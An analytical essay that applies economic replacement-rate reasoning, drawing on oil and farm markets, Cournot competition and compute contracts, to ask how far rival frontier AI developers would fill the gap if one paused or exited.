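# How far other AI developers would replace a frontier developer that stops or slows

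## The claim that someone else would build it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability of the day. Only a handful exist, most of them American, and they compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. When a critic or an employee asks one of them to stop, a common reply is that its rivals would do the work anyway, so stopping would change little. People usually offer this reply in arguments about ethics or national security, but it rests on an economic prediction. An energy analyst makes the same kind of prediction when estimating whether other oil fields will pump more after a large one closes.

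The replacement rate is the share of a stopping developer's lost contribution to capability supply that other developers make up through extra work. Capability supply is the rate at which frontier developers together produce more capable models. If the replacement rate is 1, the others make up the whole loss. If it is 0, they make up none of it, and if it is negative, they slow down too. Anyone who says that stopping changes little because someone else would build it is predicting a rate close to 1, though hardly anyone puts it that way.

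The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the claim bluntly in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes it more carefully. Earlier versions of its rules on catastrophic risk required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, and the current text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason: if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety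 promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Most of these statements predict only that rivals will continue, which is not enough to show that they would replace a developer that stops. Suppose there are five developers that contribute equally, and one stops. If the other four carry on exactly as before, capability supply falls by a fifth (leaving aside work that the five duplicate) and the replacement rate is 0. The four replace some of the lost supply only if they do more than they otherwise would have. Bessent may well be right that Chinese developers would not pause, but it does not follow that they would speed up because an American company had paused.

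Continued work by rivals supports the claim that the technology will eventually arrive. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology can be invented, someone will invent it sooner or later. Even if that is true, it leaves open how much later the world would reach a given capability because one developer stopped or slowed. That delay could be a month or three years.

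Rivals will fill the gap only if they are both willing and able to expand. Evidence that they are willing does little to show that they are able, and vice versa.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether other developers would want to replace one that stopped. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday in September. Companies eager to take a competitor's share do not usually talk like that. But Martin reads their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a general slowdown but none will slow alone without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and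 investors would punish restraint. A chief executive can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still order more chips when a rival drops out.

A company can have every reason to double its research and still be unable to, if there is no spare data centre to rent or there are no experienced people to hire. The remaining developers' ability to expand depends on who they are and what resources they have.

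### The suppliers and their inputs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development in late 2026, according to the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, which PyTorchKR summarized in *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026). The order among them shifts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The previous high was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

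Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, have fewer chips than the leaders but still a great many. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing how many operations each can perform.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | 90 per cent interval |
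|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Anthropic's median is about a fifth of the sum of the five medians. The intervals are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, because outsiders have to guess how much of the parent company's fleet each AI laboratory uses. The figures are also a year old, and Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the amount of new computing capacity the industry adds each quarter doubles every nine months.

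The table includes no Chinese developers because of the order in which Epoch AI's researchers did the work, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The researchers regard the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers in principle, because these compete on capability with fewer resources. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on tests of hacking ability as the best closed models had only six or seven months earlier. A developer can evidently follow close behind on a small budget, but it is much more doubtful whether it could also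 take over a leader's share of the work.

All these companies use the same inputs: chips and the power to run them, specialized staff, capital, and knowledge.

AI developers use chips for research and for serving customers. Research compute covers training, the long computation that fits a model to data and gives it its abilities, and the experiments that guide training. Serving customers, or inference, means running a finished model to answer people's requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its chips roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If other developers resemble OpenAI, one that stopped frontier work but kept selling its existing models would free about half its chips.

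Frontier development requires considerable power. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Rivals might in principle bid for the large amount of computing power outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, while Google and Meta as whole companies owned about a third of the world total and used only part of it for frontier work. But other users already occupy most of the capacity outside the frontier laboratories, and a rival would have to outbid them.

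People are harder to add. Staff at these companies manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and often need doctoral training, which takes years, as Brookings' *Researchers united* points out. Standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year. Pay at that level suggests that a rival expanding quickly would mostly hire from other developers. Hiring a researcher from another frontier developer normally slows that developer's work, but if it has already stopped, there is no frontier work to slow.

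All of this takes capital, and the amounts have grown very fast. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The money comes from investors and customers. According to PyTorchKR's summary of Benaich's figures, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. If either company stopped selling, some of its customers would look to spend that money with another supplier.

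Unlike the other inputs, knowledge can be used by several companies at once. Developers learn from one another's publications, products and former employees, and economists call the part they do not fully pay for a spillover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that his own company has this effect, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leader's work speeds up its followers, they lose that help when the leader stops, which weakens the claim that they would fill the gap.

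### Four things that "stopping" can mean

People conflate at least four events when they talk about a developer stopping, and each leaves rivals with different inputs.

The most drastic case is exit, in which the developer ends frontier work for good and its chips and staff become available to others. Rivals could hire its researchers, sign its customers and take over its computing power without waiting for new data centres. Anthropic or OpenAI would have little hardware to sell, since their rented chips would go back to the cloud companies, one of which, Google, is also a frontier developer. Replacement should be most complete in this case, though perhaps not immediate, because teams take time to re-form and some people would leave the field.

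A developer that keeps its chips and staff during a pause, by contrast, holds them off the market, so rivals that wanted to expand would have to compete for chips and people elsewhere. The expected length of the pause also matters. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), describes a pause in which a company halts its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments, but resumes if the others do not follow. A competitor that expects the company to resume within months has little reason to sign a long lease because of the pause.

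Irving's plan also moves staff to other work instead of laying them off. Some would go to products and some to alignment, which is research on making models behave as their developers intend. Rivals then cannot hire those staff or use the company's chips, as they could in a simple pause, but the company still affects the market. If it uses its research chips to serve customers, it can sell more of its existing models, which could take revenue from the rivals that are supposed to be expanding. Its alignment results might help those rivals, however. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and a technique that makes a model safe enough to sell may bring its release forward.

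Delayed release is the mildest of the four, and barely a slowdown if training continues. The developer can still use the model internally. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported. Holding back such a model keeps customers from using it and rivals from studying it, and a competitor may well pick up the sales. But the developer can continue its research with the new model's help, so there may be no gap in capabilities for other developers to fill.

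Developers distinguish between some of these events in their documents. Anthropic refers to delaying "development and/or deployment", and Amodei insists that the "pacing" he proposes means taking enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. An estimate of what rivals would do after a bankruptcy does not automatically apply to a policy of that kind.

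### What rests on the number

Anthropic's policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly by what it calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument needs no prediction about replacement if a rival's equally capable and equally unguarded model is already available, because a criminal who can use that model gains little from one more. But when a developer is deciding whether to push the frontier forward, its contribution is small only if others would have pushed it just as far without the developer, which means a replacement rate near 1.

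The conclusion depends heavily on the replacement rate. Suppose a developer accounts for a fifth of capability supply. At a rate of 0.95, its departure lowers the total by 1 per cent, which the developer might fairly call negligible. At 0.5, the total falls by 10 per cent. A board told only that rivals would largely or partly fill the gap cannot tell which rate it is relying on.

Anthropic sets procedural requirements for such arguments. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also use the report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done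 to warn the public. These requirements don't include estimating how much more competitors would do if Anthropic did less.

OpenAI's equivalent rule relies less on prediction because it applies only after a competitor has acted. The company's *Preparedness Framework* lets it relax its safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. By contrast, a company that declines to stop because others would step in is acting on a prediction about what they would do.

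Even a well-founded estimate of the replacement rate would not settle whether a developer should stop, since the replacement work may be more or less dangerous than the original. Anthropic's worry about the weakest protections is an example. If careless companies supplied half of the missing work, the world might be worse off even though AI development had slowed. In the policy, Anthropic makes a different promise for the case where it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. That promise makes sense only if rivals cannot immediately replace a leader's work.

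In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the new policy's candour but feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Every frontier developer can point to the others, assume a replacement rate near 1 and conclude that its own contribution to the risk is slight, but this reasoning does not reduce the risk they create together.

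## Choosing what to measure

Before estimating how much of the gap rivals would fill, an analyst has to decide what the gap consists of. This is easy for oil, because barrels are simple to count and much alike. Economists use a short formula to estimate how much of the oil one producer leaves in the ground other producers would supply instead. The same formula gives a first estimate for AI and shows which facts about rivals and customers the answer depends on.

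### A formula for the replacement rate

Suppose a market sells 100 units a year, and a supplier that makes 25 of them leaves. At the old price, buyers still want 100 units but the remaining suppliers offer only 75, so the price rises. The higher price leads the remaining suppliers to produce more and some buyers to buy less, until supply matches demand. The share of the 25 units that the remaining suppliers replace depends on how strongly suppliers and buyers respond to the price.

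Supply elasticity, written e_S, is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the reward for it rises by one per cent. In an ordinary market the reward is the price. Demand elasticity, e_D, is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price rises by one per cent, and it is normally negative. Let s be the departing supplier's share of the market and x the proportional rise in price. The remaining suppliers had a share of 1 − s, so they add (1 − s) × e_S × x. Buyers give up |e_D| × x, where the bars remove the minus sign. The price stops rising when these two amounts together equal the missing supply:

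s = (1 − s) × e_S × x + |e_D| × x

The replacement rate R is the suppliers' part of the right-hand side divided by the whole of it. The price rise x cancels, which leaves:

R = (1 − s) × e_S / ((1 − s) × e_S + |e_D|)

In the example, s is 0.25. If the demand elasticity is −1.5 and the remaining suppliers' supply elasticity is only 0.5, perhaps because factories take years to build, the price rises by about 13 per cent. The remaining suppliers expand by a little under 7 per cent, which adds 5 units, and buyers give up the other 20, so R is 0.20. If the supply elasticity were 3, the price would rise by less than 7 per cent, but the remaining suppliers would add 15 units and R would be 0.60.

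An elasticity of −1.5 probably overstates how much buyers of AI services would cut back in the short run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Several companies often sell the same open model (one that anyone may download and run) at different prices. The researchers compared these companies' daily sales and found that a price one per cent higher went with sales about 1.1 per cent lower. Some of the lost customers bought the same model from a cheaper seller, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, and the researchers say substantially smaller. They add that it may be larger over several years, since firms take time to decide whether to use AI at all.

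The table shows how R changes with both elasticities when the departing supplier had a quarter of the market. The −0.5 illustrates "substantially smaller" and is not an estimate.

| Supply elasticity of the others | R if demand elasticity is −0.5 | R if it is −1.1 | R if it is −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

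When customers badly need a product, they bid up its price until another supplier provides it, which raises the replacement rate. This can't happen if no other supplier is able to expand.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same formula for oil without the 1 − s, because a single oil field is a tiny share of world supply. They stress that the supply elasticity must measure how producers respond to price changes around the current price. A field that would pump the same amount at any price near today's adds nothing to the elasticity, however profitable it is. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that already rents every chip and hires every researcher it can get also adds nothing.

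The formula is an approximation for small changes, and losing a quarter of a market is a large change. If both elasticities stayed constant at every price, the exact answers in the two worked cases would be only slightly different, at 0.22 and 0.63 instead of 0.20 and 0.60. The error is more serious if the elasticity changes as the price moves. For example, suppliers may manage the first 5 per cent of expansion with overtime and idle equipment but need a new plant for the next 20 per cent.

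### When only a few suppliers compete

The formula also treats each supplier as too small to affect the price. But when a company with a fifth of a market expands, it pushes down the price of everything it sells, so it holds back. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the consequences in 1838 for two owners of mineral springs. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price settles at the level at which buyers will take everything produced.

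Assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that each firm can make any quantity at the same cost per unit. If the price is p = a − bQ, where Q is total output, a firm with unit cost c earns most by producing (p − c)/b. When the price rises by some amount, each firm then adds exactly as much output as all the buyers together give up. If there were n firms before one left, the n − 1 that remain add n − 1 units for every unit that buyers lose. Hence:

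R = (n − 1)/n

With four equal firms, R is 75 per cent. Suppose buyers would take 100 units if the price equalled the cost. The four firms would make 20 units each, or 80 in total. If one leaves, the other three would make 25 each, or 75 in total. Total output falls by only 5 units because the remaining firms replace 15 of the 20 that the departed firm made.

This case bears on AI because a few companies dominate the sale of access to models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the combined share of the four largest at 81 per cent in early 2026, down from about 95 per cent three years earlier. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that each of the three surviving firms can grow by the required quarter at constant unit cost. In Du's account, the cost of running AI models instead falls as a company uses its chips more fully, until the company runs out of chips.

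If the three remaining competitors were already at capacity, R would be 0 at first, and customers would pay more or do without. If each could grow by a tenth, from 20 units to 22, they would replace 6 of the missing 20, and R would be 0.30. The 75 per cent is best read as the share that three competitors would choose to replace if capacity didn't limit them. How close they get to it depends on how much spare equipment they have.

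### Estimates for oil and farm products

Economists can seldom observe replacement directly, even for ordinary goods. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more as a result, nobody can trace the extra half barrel to the closure. The Ivey Energy Centre, a Canadian research group, notes that measuring replacement requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. In practice, economists estimate the elasticities from past price changes and put them into the formula.

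Prest and colleagues did this for oil, where replacement is usually called leakage. They collected 21 published estimates of the demand elasticity, after discarding those that covered only about a month and three that looked implausible. Many were for petrol, and they halved these because crude oil makes up about half of petrol's retail price. The resulting estimates ranged from −0.12 to −0.53, with an average of −0.33. They found only nine estimates of the supply elasticity, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and averaged 0.42. The two averages give a replacement rate of 56 per cent, and drawing pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times gave almost the same average. The least and most favourable pairings give 32 and 82 per cent, a wide range for a market that economists have studied for decades.

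Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute got a similar figure from their own model of a ban on new fossil fuel leases on US federal land. Pete Erickson, a co-author, told the climate news site DeSmog that the world consumes roughly half a barrel less for every barrel the United States does not extract. That makes R about 0.5.

Prest and colleagues reject the claim, once used by American officials and oil companies to argue for domestic drilling, that foreign producers would replace every barrel left in the ground. AI developers make much the same argument for carrying on. Replacement of 100 per cent would require either drivers who never cut back when petrol becomes more expensive, or producers who could expand indefinitely without the price rising. Their estimates still allow for a high replacement rate, which would offset a substantial part of the emissions saved by closing a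 field.

They also found that the emissions saved depend on who replaces the oil. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions over its life, compared with a world average of 520. Leaving that barrel in the ground saves about 350 kilograms if ordinary producers replace part of it, but only about 280 if other oil-sands producers do, even though R is the same. For AI, this would mean weighting the replacement work by how dangerous it is.

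For farm products, the best-known figures come from Norwood and Lusk (2011), *Compassion, by the pound*, a book by two agricultural economists on farm animal welfare. If someone gives up a pound of beef, the price falls slightly, so farmers produce less and other people eat more. Tomasik (2009), *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, lists the figures from a draft of the book. For each unit a consumer gives up, production falls by 0.56 units for milk, 0.68 for beef, 0.69 for veal, 0.74 for pork, 0.76 for chicken and 0.91 for eggs.

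These figures also serve as replacement rates for a small producer that leaves. The farmers' share of the adjustment, e_S / (e_S + |e_D|), measures both how much farmers cut back when a consumer leaves and how much other farmers expand when a producer leaves. On these numbers, rivals would replace 56 per cent of a small dairy's milk and 91 per cent of a small egg farm's eggs. The rates differ partly because egg producers can enlarge a flock much faster than ranchers can build up a herd.

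Economists' estimates of R mostly fall between a half and nine-tenths. None of these products requires scarce scientists or chips that only one or two companies know how to make, so the range can't be used to estimate R for AI. But it suggests that a rate of exactly 1 would be a special case that needs its own evidence.

### The short run and the long run

All these elasticities depend on how long people have to respond. Purdue University's *A Gentle Critique of Agricultural Supply Theory* gives the textbook account for corn, in which farmers can't change their supply at all in the very short run after a price change, but can change it a little in the short run and a lot in the long run. Prest and colleagues note that estimates for oil over a few months are often too small to distinguish from zero. Buyers also respond more over time, for instance by replacing their cars. R can therefore rise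 or fall over time, depending on whether suppliers or buyers adjust faster, though it must start near zero if no supplier has spare capacity.

For oil, Prest and colleagues use long-run values, partly because traders can store a barrel and sell it later. Du points out that customers use up the output of AI services on purchase and cannot resell it, so AI services cannot be stored in this way. Other developers also cannot go back and do the research that nobody did during a six-month pause. An estimate for a short pause should use the responses possible within the pause, even if R would be much higher after five years.

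Some people argue that R should be close to 1 for almost any product in the long run. In *How much does consumption affect production*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant objects that estimates for chicken rely on short-run elasticities and says 1 would be a better starting assumption for the long run. If new farms can produce at the same cost as old ones, they will keep opening until the price returns to its earlier level, leaving buyers no reason to cut back. A reply in the same discussion is that producers' costs differ. Those with the highest costs close first when demand falls, so when demand rises, expansion brings in producers with higher costs and the price stays up.

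The disagreement is about whether an industry has constant or increasing costs. In another LessWrong discussion, *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates*, a defender of constant costs gives the example of haircuts, which don't get much more expensive as a country's population grows. The reply is that haircuts consist mostly of labour, and a larger population includes more barbers. An industry can expand at constant cost if the supply of its inputs grows with it.

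Four developers could fully replace a fifth in the long run if more chips, power and trained researchers became available at roughly the old cost. If any of these stayed scarce, the developers would bid against one another for it and R would stay below 1. Growth is also easy to mistake for replacement in a fast-growing industry. For example, data centres that rivals had ordered before the developer stopped would have opened anyway, so they should not be counted as replacement.

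### How AI capability differs from oil

The formula requires a price that rises when a supplier leaves, but AI capability has no single price. Du found models on sale in March 2026 for $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Better models cost more, but quality explains only part of the gap. Demirer and colleagues report that models with the same scores on intelligence tests can differ in price by up to a hundredfold. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet by December 2025 they accounted for only about a quarter of use on OpenRouter.

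Customers evidently do not treat one model as a perfect substitute for another, and a single market price for "AI" would not show this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nearly all its initial use on OpenRouter came from customers of the previous Claude model, and rivals' models lost very little use.

Developers fund frontier research in the hope of having a better model later, rather than selling the research by the unit. Their reward is therefore whatever they expect that model to earn, along with the investment and prestige it might attract. If one developer left, the reward for the others could rise because there would be more customers to win, or fall if the companies had been spending mainly to keep up with one another.

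Knowledge also differs from oil because any number of companies can use the same training method, while only one person can burn a given barrel. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies selling access to a single open model. A departing developer's contribution may therefore be larger or smaller than its share of the industry's chips. If it had published methods that everyone used, the loss would exceed its share. If three other laboratories were already running the same experiments, little would be lost, even if none of them did anything extra. The definition of R measures the lost contribution as the fall in capability supply that would follow if the others carried on exactly as before, so duplication reduces that loss rather than raising the replacement rate.

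If one laboratory fails to make a discovery, the others can still make it, whereas oil that one company leaves in the ground generally stays there. Given enough time, the other laboratories might make every discovery that the departed developer would have made. An analyst who counted discoveries over a long enough period would find a replacement rate of 1 for almost any departure, whether the others had taken three months or twenty years to catch up.

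Finally, the capability frontier depends only on the best model, whereas every producer's barrels add to the world's oil supply. If three developers' best models score 100, 95 and 90 on some scale and the developer at 90 disappears, the best available model still scores 100. That developer's customers may still be badly inconvenienced, because most people don't use the best model. On the index that Demirer and colleagues used, models that scored about 0.6 or less accounted for nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025, when the top score was above 0.7.

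A single replacement rate for "AI" would be misleading because research input, the volume of service and delay can each have a different rate after the same departure.

### Research input and service

Research input is the chip time and researchers' working hours that developers put into making better models, and the money that pays for both. Of the three measures, it is the easiest to count. It works differently from barrels because a developer that exits leaves the chip market as a buyer, like the consumer who gives up milk. For each unit that consumer gives up, dairies produce 0.56 of a unit less and other people drink the remaining 0.44. Chip makers and cloud companies can't quickly undo what they have built, so in the short run other users would take up nearly all the chips that a departing developer released. The slow response of supply therefore pushes R up here, although it keeps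 R down in the market for AI services.

However, the other users might not be frontier developers. They could include a bank or a film studio, and only chips used for frontier research count towards R. A developer that slows down without stopping releases no chips. Even if the rate for chips were 1, the rate for progress could be lower, because other developers may achieve less with the same chips.

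The volume of service is the amount of useful work that AI models do for customers, which an analyst might count in tokens at a given level of quality. The market formula and the Cournot model fit this quantity best. People who worry about automation, or about criminals using widely available models, have good reason to care about it. But it is a poor measure of how fast models improve. A competitor might take over every customer of a developer that left the market within weeks and do no more research than before. If it were short of chips, it might even serve the new customers with chips it had been using for experiments, in which case its replacement of research would be negative even though its replacement of service was positive.

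If a developer points out that its rivals are eager to win its customers, it has shown that they would replace its sales, but it still has to show that they would replace its research.

### Delay

Delay is the most important measure for anyone who wants more time to prepare for a given capability, whether by testing safeguards or passing laws. It combines the one-time loss of the leader's lead with a lasting slowdown in progress.

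Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of the next and would reach some capability in 24 months. If it stops today, its last model remains the best in the world until the second developer catches up. The second developer would need 27 months to reach the capability, so even if progress continues at the old pace, the capability arrives three months late.

Now suppose that the leader had contributed a fifth of capability supply, and that all developers advance at a pace set by the total because they learn from one another. If the others replace half of the leader's contribution, the pace falls by a tenth. Work that would have taken them 27 months now takes 30. The total delay is six months, of which three come from losing the leader's head start and three from the slower pace. The table applies the same assumptions to nearer and more distant capabilities.

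| When the leader would have got there | Delay from lost lead | Delay from lost pace | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 60 months | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |

The developer's lead accounts for most of the delay in reaching capabilities that are close, and how rivals respond hardly matters. The delay in reaching distant capabilities comes mostly from slower progress, so it depends heavily on the replacement rate.

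The lost lead also explains how there can be a real delay even at a replacement rate of 1. If the other developers made up the leader's whole contribution from the first day, the pace of progress would not fall, but the world would still be three months late. To avoid this delay, they would have to do 27 months of work in 24, an eighth faster than the pace before the leader stopped. On these assumptions, that would take a replacement rate of about 1.6 for two years.

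R therefore depends on whether the analyst measures pace or delay. If other developers did not respond, the pace would fall by a fifth and the 24-month capability would arrive almost ten months late. Their extra work restores half of the lost pace but shortens the delay by only a little under 40 per cent, to six months. Anyone who quotes a replacement rate of one half should say whether it refers to pace or delay.

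When a developer that is not in the lead stops, no lead is lost, so the only delay comes from the slower pace afterwards. If the second or third company in the example left instead, and it too had contributed a fifth of the pace, the 24-month capability would be delayed by less than three months if others again replaced half of that contribution. The difference between losing the leader and losing another company depends on how large leads are in practice, which a company's share of the industry's chips does not show.

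If rivals carry on as planned, they replace a paused leader only when the pause is longer than its lead. If a leader with a three-month lead stops for two months and then resumes at its old speed, it will still be a month ahead of the second developer. The capability arrives two months late, and rivals shorten that delay only if they speed up enough to overtake the leader. If the leader stops for six months, the second developer passes it after three, so the frontier is delayed by only three months, and a longer pause would not add to that delay.

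## Tracing the chips and power

Rivals need computing power to replace the experiments and training runs of a developer that stops. Some of that power may come from the stopping developer, if its capacity passes to them. The rest has to come from new chips in new data centres. A transfer can take weeks, but new capacity takes years unless somebody has already started building it, so an estimate should treat the two separately.

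### Why scarcity cuts both ways

Suppose frontier developers use 100 units of research compute, of which the leaver holds 25 and its rivals 75. Chips are scarce, with every data centre full and next year's output already sold, and the rivals would rent more at today's price if they could. If the leaver pauses and keeps its chips, the rivals still have 75 units, so the replacement rate for research compute is 0. If the leaver gives its chips up, the 25 units go to the highest bidders. Suppose the rivals get 20, and a bank and a film studio get the other 5. The replacement rate is then 0.80, and it could reach that level within weeks.

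Now suppose that chips are so plentiful that some stand idle. The rivals already rent as many as they want. The departure gives them customers to win, so they want 10 more units. They can rent those from the idle stock whether or not the leaver keeps its chips, so the rate is 0.40 either way.

| Market for chips | Replacement rate if the leaver keeps its 25 units | Replacement rate if it releases them |
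|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scarce | 0 | 0.80 |

A chip shortage reduces replacement if the developer keeps its chips and increases it if the developer releases them. Many arguments miss this distinction. A shortage can keep rivals from filling the gap when a developer pauses and keeps its chips, but not when it goes bankrupt and gives them up. Rivals would take over a bankrupt developer's chips, but that is no reason for a company to avoid a pause if it could hold on to its own chips for six months.

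Most real cases would be mixed, because the industry is growing fast. Suppose the 100 units would have become 200 within a year, and the leaver's 25 would have become 50. The leaver pauses, keeps the 25 units it has and gives up the 25 still to come. If rivals obtain 20 of those, they have replaced 20 of the 50 units the leaver would have been using by the end of the year, so the replacement rate rises from 0 to 0.40. For a developer that doubles its computing power every year, what it does with its orders soon matters as much as what it does with the chips it already has.

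Rivals can also increase their research compute without new chips by using less of their compute to serve customers, though this is harder if customers of the developer that stops or slows switch to them.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes its business ahead of a public sale of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, as of the 10 November amendment to that filing, Anthropic had purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. The company expects about half to come due before the end of 2030.

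Anthropic rents most of the capacity it uses today from cloud providers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists its minimum payments: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach. It can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. With each minimum spread evenly over its contract's term, the three come to about $34 billion a year.

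A paused Anthropic would owe this money whether it kept the chips or released them, so it would keep them by default. To save money by releasing them, it would have to negotiate with the cloud company. That should be easy in a shortage, when the cloud company could rent the chips to someone else and lose little, but in a glut the cloud company would insist on its minimum payment. A shortage would therefore make the chips easier to release as well as more valuable to rivals.

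The cloud companies that rent computing capacity to a frontier developer would have the first chance to use whatever it gave up. Google develops frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google could probably use returned capacity almost at once, since the buildings, power and cooling are already in place.

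An outside rival would be slower to use the chips if its software didn't suit them. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. It distributes work among them with a program that took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reports. A developer that has written its training software for Nvidia's chips could move into Nvidia capacity quickly but would have to adapt that software to use TPUs well. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's own computing power, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Google DeepMind is therefore best placed to take over Anthropic's TPUs. Moving is expensive even for a company that can use every kind of chip. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, estimated that an emergency move off the capacity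 Anthropic rents from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That was between two and four months' rent at the price SpaceX had published by then.

Chips that a developer owns raise fewer contractual problems. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large fleets, so if one of them stopped frontier work, it could use the chips for its other products or rent them out. Tenants would use the chips over a network, so no hardware would have to move. However, The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that SpaceX's short lease to Anthropic let SpaceX reclaim the capacity if its own Grok models needed more. A tenant that might lose its chips at three months' notice has good reason not to plan a long training run around them.

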